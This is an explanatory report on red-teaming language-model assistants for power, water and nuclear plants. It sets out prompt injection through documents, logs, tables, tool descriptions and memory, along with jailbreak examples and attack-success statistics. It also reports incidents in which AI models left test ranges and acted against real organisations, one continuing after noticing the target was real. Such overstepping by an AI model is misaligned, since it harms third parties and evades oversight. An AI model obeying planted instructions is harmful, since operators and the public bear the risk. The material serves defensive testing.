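# Red-teaming generative AI for critical infrastructure: prompt injection and behavioural robustness before deployment

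## Generative AI in critical infrastructure and what red-teaming tests

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Most of the systems discussed here use large language models (LLMs), which write a reply by predicting one fragment of text at a time. Electricity companies, water suppliers and other operators of critical infrastructure (the services a society cannot do without) have begun to use generative AI to search documents and advise staff. Researchers are also building versions that read plant data, call other software and propose actions on physical equipment. An attacker can sometimes redirect such a system with a well-placed sentence, and the system can also fail without an attacker when its operating conditions change. Red teams try to find both kinds of failure before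 an operator puts the system into service.

### Operational technology and its layers

Water and power companies run their machinery with operational technology (OT), which consists of the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. The US standards institute, NIST, also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access control as OT, and says OT is used in every critical infrastructure sector.

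Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, a stack of numbered levels with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. Measurements travel up and commands travel down, and firewalls and controlled pathways separate the levels. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, listed established and possible uses of AI for each level.

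| Level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or production line | Lightweight predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the supervisory systems behind them | Early detection of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
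| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past measurements) and site management systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT, business planning, analysis of exported plant data | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together |

Predictive models trained on sensor data mostly belong to levels 0 to 3 in this scheme, and LLMs to levels 4 and 5. A wrong answer from a model on the business network misleads a person, who must still act before any valve moves. The lower the level a model's output reaches, the fewer people and checks there are between that output and the physical equipment.

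Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically also have a safety instrumented system, whose sensors and logic bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls cannot disable it, though some modern designs let the two communicate.

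### Language models in service and in prototype

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant that supplies about 8 per cent of California's electricity, already uses generative AI to search documents. It was the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The start-up Atomic Canyon trained nuclear-specific models on the laboratory's supercomputer. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, introduced Atomic Canyon's search tool, Neutron Enterprise, in stages. In April 2025, workers used it only to navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, some of them decades old, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

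Business Insider (2026) reports an estimate by Diablo Canyon's Zawalick that the tool would cut the time a team needs to gather documents for one valve repair from about 180 days to 40. This is the customer's own projection, and nobody has published a measured comparison. Executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon also told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. If it does, the evidence from testing it as a search tool will not carry over, because drafting the wrong work order is a different failure from returning the wrong page, even if the underlying model is the same.

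In October, Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities across the wider industry use AI to help forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. "AI" here covers far more than language models. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without those records, a red team would struggle to explain how an attack worked.

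Other uses are still at the funding or research stage. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to help run the grid, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which assess how a new power station or large customer would affect the network. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues) describes a prototype for defending a fleet of small modular reactors against cyber attack. A supervising model assigns work to two others. One has read-only access to the simulated plant and inspects it for weaknesses, and the other drafts repairs. Fixed rules filter inputs and outputs, and a person decides on any action that would change how the system behaves. The prototype is not connected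 to a working reactor.

Language models would move down to levels 2 and 3 if they were used to summarise alarms, give maintenance advice based on live readings or propose control actions. CISA and ASD’s ACSC accept that AI may make recommendations to operators at those levels, but they say LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer and an operator may act on it.

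### How data becomes an instruction

An LLM agent is a large language model that can call tools, read outside data and take several steps towards a goal. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it does the rest. Suppose an engineer asks a maintenance agent why a pump keeps tripping. The program combines the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the engineer's question into one text. The model continues this text with a request for the pump's old work orders. The program recognises the request, fetches the work orders, adds them to the text and runs the model again. The model's next output might be another request, a draft work order or the answer.

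The model receives everything in this loop as one stream, so a sentence in an old work order that reads like a command arrives in the same form as the operator's own instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls this "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the model has no built-in way to verify where a passage came from or how much authority it should carry. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give instructions priority. Both measures make confusion less likely, but neither enforces a boundary between data and instructions.

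Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written website runs them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads people into expecting an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next fragment from all the text so far. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into using. On this view, designers should assume that an attacker may get to use any tool the agent can use, and limit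 the tools accordingly. If the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may not suit the job.

### The vocabulary of attack and failure

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task when the passage contained instructions to do something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, which keeps instructions separate from data. Seven months later, Willison added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with existing models.

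In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text to the model. At a plant, a contractor with a valid login might tell the maintenance assistant to disregard its instructions and list a locked-out pump as available.

The *indirect* form hides the text in data that the model will read later. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced it when most people still assumed that the attacker had to be the user. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. It also noted that a model working offline is exposed if someone can tamper with the documents it retrieves. This matters for plants whose first use of an LLM is document search. For instance, a supplier's manual could carry a hidden sentence that makes the assistant leave a recall notice out of its answers.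 The person asking has done nothing wrong and may notice nothing odd.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model break its own rules on what it may say or do. An impatient technician might describe bypassing a safety interlock as a training exercise to get instructions that the assistant should refuse to give. Writers do not always distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections, and one message can be both. The distinction matters because an injection can succeed without breaking the model's rules, by requesting an ordinary action, such as closing a valve, on behalf of someone who is not authorised to request it.

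*Behavioural robustness* is how far a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs, tools or surroundings change. Unlike the previous two terms, it covers failures that nobody caused on purpose. For example, if a replacement sensor reports pressure in kilopascals where the old one used bar, a robust assistant notices the mismatch or asks about it, while a fragile one recommends opening a relief valve.

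The usual measure of an attack is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or sessions that reach the attacker's goal. Each study defines its own attempts and goals, and these definitions can change the rate a great deal. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts to get a false work order out of a maintenance agent, spread evenly over 20 sessions. If ten attempts succeed across eight sessions, the rate is 5 per cent by attempt and 40 per cent by session. The session rate matters more to an operator whose attackers can keep trying.

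### Red-teaming beside other kinds of test

Red-teaming an LLM system most closely resembles penetration testing. A penetration tester looks for a way into a network, such as an unpatched server or a shared password, and the repair is often a patch that someone can verify by trying the same route again. A red team working on an LLM system may never break into anything, because it can use an ordinary account or plant a document where the system will look for one. Its results are also less repeatable. Developers usually build some randomness into an LLM's replies, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try, and a repair that seems to work may have passed its test by chance. The two kinds of test overlap because someone has to get the planted document into the files the system searches, and a thorough exercise tests that step too.

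Benchmark scoring gives every model the same tasks and marks the answers by the same rule, which makes it a good way to compare two products. But the tasks stay the same even when a model is doing well on them, whereas an adversary would rewrite an attack that wasn't working.

A red team starts from a failure that the operator fears and looks for a path that leads to it, whereas accident investigators start from a failure that happened and work back to its causes. Red-teaming is often the only option for a system that has not entered service, because there are no accidents to study.

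### What is different about infrastructure

A faulty office assistant may cause someone to lose data or money, but failures in OT can also kill people and damage equipment and the surrounding environment. NIST puts safety ahead of data confidentiality and rejects any security measure that impairs safety. Restarting a misbehaving machine is normal in an office but usually unacceptable in a plant, where engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. An AI system that halts the process whenever it is uncertain can therefore cause the same disruption an attacker might seek. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI may cause needless downtime or safety incidents. A sensible test counts both unnecessary shutdowns and dangerous commands that go through as failures.

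OT components also stay in service longer than IT components, typically 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five, according to NIST. Older devices may lack encryption, error logging or passwords, so a tester cannot assume that a controller will reject a bad command from a system above it. Both the vendor and the plant test OT updates. The language model above the controllers may change many times while they are in service.

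A red team cannot simply practise on a live plant, because OT networks are sensitive to small delays and a test that would only slow an office network can disturb a physical process. NIST advises penetration testers to use replicas or simulations, or to take equipment offline, preferably during a planned outage. It also advises them to make sure that tests on the office network do not spread into the plant. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues worked in a simulation that imitates industrial controllers and supervisory systems in isolated software containers. The reliability of results from a simulation depends on how closely it matches the real plant.

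Before deployment, a red team must test whether an adversary can steer the system and whether the system still behaves well when conditions change with no adversary present. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, since an assistant might ignore every planted instruction and still misread a renamed sensor. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that an alteration to the production process can be enough to degrade a model's performance. It can also be hard to tell from the control room whether an adversary caused a failure. A pressure reading may be wrong because someone falsified it or because the sensor has drifted, and an agent that relies on the reading will give the same bad advice in both cases.

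## How a red-team exercise is designed

Most published advice on red-teaming generative AI comes from practitioners, and little of it concerns industrial plants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), one of the fullest accounts, draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had completed by October 2024. The team tested both standalone models and the assistants and plug-ins built on them. It concluded that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, that testers should attack the whole system as well as the model, and that automation helps but cannot replace human judgement. It also concluded that LLMs introduce new weaknesses without removing existing software flaws, and that the work of securing them never ends.

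The team reached these conclusions by reviewing its own work. It illustrates them with five case studies, none involving industrial equipment, and doesn't report how often each attack succeeded or each weakness turned up. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "simple attacks often work" describes most of the operations or a memorable few, which makes the report a good source of methods but a poor one for failure rates. Microsoft also built or sold many of the products, employed the testers and decided what to publish, so it had reasons to leave out its most embarrassing cases. However, its testers could reach parts of a product that outsiders rarely see, and some of their advice would not make good marketing, such as telling designers to assume that an LLM given untrusted input can produce any output.

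OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide from a community of software security specialists, describes the steps of an exercise in more detail. It covers AI systems in general and reports no experiments of its own, so applying it to a plant takes some judgement.

### The loss to prevent

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to decide which harm they are worried about before they choose attacks. A team that starts from a list of attacks may find plenty of odd behaviour that doesn't threaten anything the operator cares about.

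Suppose a water company is considering an assistant for its treatment works. The assistant reads alarms, sensor history, work orders and suppliers' manuals, answers questions, and drafts changes to the chlorine dose, which an operator must approve. The red team needs a goal that an engineer can check, such as "water leaves the works with chlorine outside the permitted range for 15 minutes". "Make the assistant misbehave" is too vague to test. For the chlorine failure to happen, the assistant must draft a bad setting, perhaps after reading a false maintenance note, an operator must approve it, and the controller must receive it. An attacker has to achieve every step, so the company can stop the attack at any of them.

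The company should also name operational losses, such as a needless shutdown or a real alarm that the assistant persuades the shift not to investigate. Some of these losses can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's framework for describing failures includes an "actor", who may be a criminal or an ordinary user who encounters the problem by accident. At the waterworks, that user could be a tired operator who types the wrong tank number.

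### What the system can reach, and who can reach it

Next, the team lists everything the assistant reads and everything it can do. The team asks who can write to each data source, which account the assistant uses for each tool, and what else that account could do. A document library that seems harmless is more worth testing if every contractor can upload to it.

The map should also cover how documents leave the system. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that deleting or correcting a source document also removes the old version from the search index and clears any temporary copies. At a waterworks, a withdrawn dosing procedure that still appears in answers could cause trouble even if no attacker planted it.

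The attacks worth trying depend on the model's abilities. A small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks wastes time, while a larger one may read and follow them. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed users' instructions better. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. A company that upgrades its assistant to a more capable model may therefore need to test more attacks.

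The team then defines its attackers by the access they start with. This is more useful than labelling them "hackers" or "activists", because the assistant receives the same text whatever the sender's motive.

| Attacker | Starting access | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No account, but can send material that staff or software will read | Puts misleading text in a customer complaint that the assistant later summarises |
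| Impersonated insider | A stolen login belonging to an employee or contractor | Questions the assistant directly or edits a work order |
| Supplier | Manuals, software updates or remote support sessions | Delivers an altered manual through the usual channel |
| Compromised component | Control of a sensor gateway, database or other agent | Returns false readings or tool results that nobody typed |

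The team should write down the assumption in each row. Giving a red team an insider's login at the start saves time and shows what a thief could do with it, but doesn't test how hard the login is to steal. OWASP AI Exchange similarly states that the likelihood of indirect prompt injection depends on the attacker's chance of altering the data unnoticed before the model reads it.

### A copy cut off from the plant

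The red team needs a copy of the system that behaves like the one the company intends to deploy. OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings. Testers should upload planted documents through the normal route, because pasting the text straight into the model bypasses any filters on that route.

Small differences in set-up can greatly change the results. The news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. A water company would learn very little from the coding result alone about an assistant that operates control-room screens.

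Outside the copy, everything the assistant could reach should be simulated or missing. The dosing controller is simulated, messages to staff are not delivered, and passwords work only on the test range. In 2026, several AI developers had problems because their ranges had openings that nobody had noticed or thought dangerous.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside test partner had left the connection open.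 One model continued its attack after noting that the target was real, while a newer one stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that the first search had missed. The company had originally described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour does not match its developers' intentions. By September it judged that the behaviour was also misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

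The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on to make its tests realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff shut everything down within an hour of a security alert, but the earliest action had happened three days before. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. Google and Meta also reported escapes, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

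The Anthropic and AISI tests are useful evidence that telling a model it is in a simulation does not isolate it. At a plant, the test system might still be connected to a live controller through a supplier's forgotten remote support link. The tests are poor evidence of how often a maintenance assistant would act outside its test environment, because they measured hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

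In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them. It recommends limiting network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, sending that traffic through a monitored gateway and building a quick way to terminate an agent. Testers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should use AI systems as red-teamers only where stray actions could not harm critical systems, which rules out using an AI attacker on any test range with a path to live controls.

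*Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in November, adds short-lived passwords and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards.

If the assistant's model runs on a vendor's servers, the range cannot be completely offline, but the company can block every other connection. Before the first attack, someone inside the range should try to reach the plant, the internet and the supplier's support line. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

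### Success, budget and stopping

Before testing starts, the team must decide what counts as a successful attack. At the waterworks, an attack might make the assistant repeat a false claim, draft a wrong dose, persuade an operator to approve that dose, or push the simulated water outside the permitted range. The same attack could have a different success rate for each outcome. Reporting only the false claims would exaggerate the danger. The team would also hide how much depends on an alert operator if it reported only how often the water left the permitted range.

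The attempt budget covers people, days and computing costs as well as the number of attacks. OWASP AI Exchange gives a sensible rule for when to stop testing for evasion, where an attacker alters an input so that a model misreads it: testers keep searching until they have spent as much effort as the relevant attacker could and would spend. The same rule suits prompt injection. If a company is worried about a hostile state that could spend months on an attack, a contractor's two-day test that finds no problems should give it little reassurance.

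The team also needs a rule for when to halt immediately, for example if any unexpected traffic leaves the range. It should not end the exercise early when the results look good, since that makes a pass more likely.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence:

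*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true attack success rate is about 1 per cent. A system with a true attack success rate of 1 per cent would withstand all 300 attempts about one time in 20. An attacker who then made 100 independent attempts on that system would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

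| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

This arithmetic matters more now that models are much harder to hijack. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted attack in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, an attack success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent is still plausible. That result is excellent for a browser assistant but could be inadequate for an assistant that drafts chlorine doses.

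Real attempts are not independent, however. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100.

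One reason for such a gap is that some attacks work far better than others on a given system. Suppose one message in 20 works every time and the rest never work, so the success rate per attempt is 5 per cent. Someone who picks a message at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through, while someone who tries 100 different messages is almost certain to succeed. A tester who replays one message 300 times therefore learns little about how the system handles other messages.

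The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of repeated attempts in tests it published in January 2025. The tests used indirect prompt injection to give agents unauthorised tasks in simulated workplaces. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each to 80 per cent with 25. Some tasks were far harder to trigger than others. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, each task would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts.

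Attackers also learn, which raises their success rate. Working with red-teamers from the UK institute, CAISI wrote new attacks for the specific model under test and tried them on tasks that the team had not used while writing them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. Testing only the existing attacks would have made the agent look fairly secure. The model dated from October 2024, so neither figure describes current systems.

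CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, particularly when the second model was less resistant than the first. A company that uses one model to check a different one therefore cannot estimate the chance that both fail by simply multiplying their failure rates.

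A bound such as 1 per cent therefore applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, for which the formula would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent. He still advised against any live system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Before relying on a vendor's security score, an operator should ask how many attack attempts the test allowed. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

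### Running the attacks

OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that each control works under normal conditions before testing it with attacks. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control never worked.

Next, the team tests the tool permissions without the model. If the waterworks assistant should only read the live dose setting, a tester sends the software that guards the controller a command to change that setting. If the command goes through, the company has a serious problem even if the model reliably refuses to send such commands, because prompt injection may remove a restriction that exists only in the model's instructions. These direct tests also avoid much of the statistical difficulty of testing the model, since a conventional access rule should give the same result every time. Testers can test the document index the same way, by searching it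 with a contractor's login and checking that nothing confidential comes back.

The team attacks the assembled system only after that. In one Microsoft operation, testers used manually written prompt injections to learn about a product's internal functions, then got the product to produce a script that used those functions to extract private data. In another, the weakness was in an outdated video-processing component, not the model. Testers who only typed hostile or deceptive messages into a chat window would probably have missed both problems.

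People are good at inventing attack routes but slow at repeating them. Microsoft's team built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations on an attack, runs long exchanges automatically and scores the replies. Running each attack many times also gives an estimate of how often it works. Long exchanges need their own tests because a model that refuses at the first message may comply by the tenth.

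The exercise should include the person who approves the assistant's drafts. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can lead a human reviewer to approve a bad action. At the waterworks, the red team might place one wrong dose among 40 correct ones late in a simulated night shift. The team should also run many ordinary tasks with no attack, to see how often the defences block legitimate changes.

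### Who belongs on the team

OWASP AI Exchange calls for expertise in machine learning and offensive security, and adds search engineers for systems that retrieve documents. A red team testing a plant's system also needs the plant's own engineers, though the nearest evidence for this comes from other specialised fields. Microsoft's testers found that an LLM could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations, neither the testers nor a model could assess the risk, so they brought in subject experts.

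In process control, whether an assistant's advice is safe can depend on plant conditions. An increase in the chlorine feed may be right when heavy rain has dirtied the river and wrong when the flow through the treatment works has halved. A security tester sees the same number in both cases, but plant engineers can say which is dangerous and whether an interlock or a routine water sample would have caught the error. Control-room operators know what a busy shift would do with the assistant's advice.

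Engineers miss some risks, especially those from actions that procedures forbid. A security tester is more likely to ask what happens when somebody takes those actions anyway. The lead tester should be someone who did not build the assistant, and at least one person present needs the authority to stop the exercise.

### Severity and the untested parts

An average success rate across all tasks can hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and running the program was among the tasks that often succeeded. The waterworks team should report a separate attack success rate for each loss it named at the start.

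OWASP AI Exchange grades severity by how much the agent can do unaided, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. It also warns against dismissing rare outcomes with grave consequences. Severity also depends on how much time there is to respond. A laboratory sample may catch a chlorine level that drifts over several hours, but there is no time to catch a pump that trips in a second.

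Each finding should come with the steps to reproduce it and the share of repetitions in which it appeared. Microsoft's red team identifies risks and its product teams fix them, sometimes over several rounds of attack and repair, as with Phi-3. A fix can introduce a new weakness, so retesting should cover more than the attack that prompted it.

The report must also list what the team did not test. OWASP AI Exchange advises setting minimum coverage at the start, including which layers to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. It treats any gap in that coverage as a finding. The waterworks report might state that nobody tested the supplier's remote link or any attack lasting longer than one shift. Management could then keep the link disconnected until someone had tested it.

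### Can red-teaming become mere reassurance?

Critics fairly complain that "red-teaming" can mean either an afternoon of typing at a chatbot or months of testing a complete system, and that a company can advertise either as red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and leave open how the field should standardise its methods and reports.

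Some incentives favour tests that find few problems. DNV sells red-teaming to infrastructure operators, and its *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries* suggests exercises for power grids, ships and factories but gives no results from any. The company lists stakeholders' trust and regulatory compliance among the benefits of red-teaming. A customer who mainly wants trust can get it more cheaply from a weak test, though a good one may well earn it too. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma Security warns in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* that government reviews of AI models could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Using outside testers does not fully solve the problem either. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a small group of research organisations to test their models.

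An individual exercise can be precise even if the term "red-teaming" is vague. A report that states the loss considered, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and what was not tested gives an engineer specific claims to dispute. An attack that the company's own staff can reproduce shows a real weakness, regardless of what the process that found it is called.

This is a better answer to the critics when a red team finds something than when it finds nothing. A report with no findings may reflect a strong system, a weak team or a small budget. The operator is less likely to read such a report generously if it decides beforehand which results would block deployment. For instance, the water company could decide that if the team finds a reproducible way to cause a wrong dose, the drafting function will stay off until the fix has withstood a new attack.

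## The families of attack an exercise covers

A red team can sort attacks by what they achieve or by their route into the system. Sorting by route is more useful to a plant, because each route usually has an owner who can monitor or close it. Most of the evidence comes from threat analyses and laboratory demonstrations on office software and robots, which show that a route can work but not how often attackers use it. In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, cited public reports in warning state and local governments that attackers were already testing prompt injection.

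### Instructions typed to the model

To message the assistant, an attacker needs an account or a terminal someone left logged in. They can then read each reply and adjust the next message.

How much a direct injection matters depends on whether the assistant has more authority than the person typing. Suppose a contractor may not change the chlorine dose, but the waterworks assistant can draft changes under its own account. A direct injection then lets the contractor draft a change to the dose. If the tools check the contractor's own permissions on every call, the injection gives the contractor no new access. For *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an office database assistant with that kind of check. They point out that jailbreaks and direct injections fail against it, because the assistant cannot fetch private records for a user who has no right to them.

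The red team should record every tool call and the account behind it, as well as the replies. A politely worded draft of a wrong dose does more harm than an outrageous reply with no tool call. Testers should also have an honest operator paste in a supplier's email containing the attacker's text, since the model then receives that text under the operator's name.

### Instructions hidden in documents, logs and tables

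An attacker using indirect injection needs no account, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five models invented industrial documents, including supplier datasheets, safety data sheets and technicians' maintenance notes, to turn into structured records such as work orders. Across 3,000 trials, 65 per cent of the planted instructions succeeded. The rate was 57 per cent when the instruction was inside the document and 73 per cent when the researchers added it to the end of the prompt.

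The attacker's aim made a large difference. In the maintenance task, instructions to replace true information with false succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while instructions to leave something out succeeded 27 per cent. Across all tasks, the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, followed 0 per cent of the orders to override its task but 45 per cent of the false corrections. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a correction looks like ordinary editing, which seems plausible. The overall success rate is less informative, because three of the five models were small open ones that almost any attack could steer. The scoring was also based only on signs of the planted text, not on whether the rest of the record was right.

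At a plant, testers should run each document through the model with and without the planted text and compare the output fields an engineer would act on, because an omission is very hard to spot from the attacked version alone.

Logs are an easy target because they constantly record text sent by outsiders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker with no credentials who sends traffic to a public server, knowing that a language model will later read the log and advise security staff. The model has no tools, but it can still label an intrusion harmless or leave it out of a summary. An attacker could do this through a water company's billing website. The red team should measure how long it takes for someone who can respond to learn of the real intrusion.

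Attackers can also hide instructions in tables. In *StruPhantom*, Feng and Pan (2025) hid them in spreadsheet and data files of the kind a plant might export from its historian. Their attacker refines the text by testing it on the same commercial model the target uses, without access to the model's internals, and publishes it in a poisoned dataset.

Some hidden text contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a comment is formatted so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate record from a trusted source. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on forged facts. In a work order, for example, the model might mistake a free-text note for the shift supervisor's approval. Against leading agent defences, forged records succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, compared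 with less than 1 per cent for ordinary planted instructions. Testers should therefore compare the author recorded in the database with the author the agent attributed the text to.

### Poisoned tools and supplier material

An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, which makes each description another piece of text that can carry instructions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside software. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, describe four ways a malicious tool provider can exploit it:

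- The provider hides instructions in its own tool's description. The model reads the full text, while the user typically sees a shortened version.
- The description changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool.
- The provider offers an honest tool and alters it after people have come to rely on it.
- The tool sends the agent to a harmful outside service.

The attacker has to publish a tool and get someone to install it. Song and colleagues uploaded a test tool to three public directories, and all three accepted it. The uploaded version was harmless and its documentation said so, which weakens this as evidence of poor screening. In a separate study, 20 participants struggled to pick out malicious tools from a mixed list. Attacks on five models succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average, though those models are now more than a year old.

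At a plant, the tool might be a supplier's connector to the historian. An update could leave the program working as before but add a line to its description instructing the agent to ignore readings from one pump. The red team should keep a copy of each description the company approved, change one during the exercise, and see whether staff or automated checks detect the change. It should also look for tool calls that the task did not require.

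### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve them in later ones, so an instruction planted in a document can stay in the notes after the document is gone. This attack, *poisoned memory*, requires no more access than any other indirect injection, and the agent may need to read the text only once.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a malicious passage to a single tool result, then had an agent continue with ordinary tasks in sequences of up to 60 sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the passage to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2 to 31 per cent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content also led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users.

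Yang and colleagues track the poison through several stages, which a red team can use as a checklist. *Insertion* means the memory system stored some form of the passage, and *retrieval* means a later session received it. *Persistence* means the original entry comes back. *Propagation* means the agent has copied the poison into new entries, so deleting the original will not be enough.

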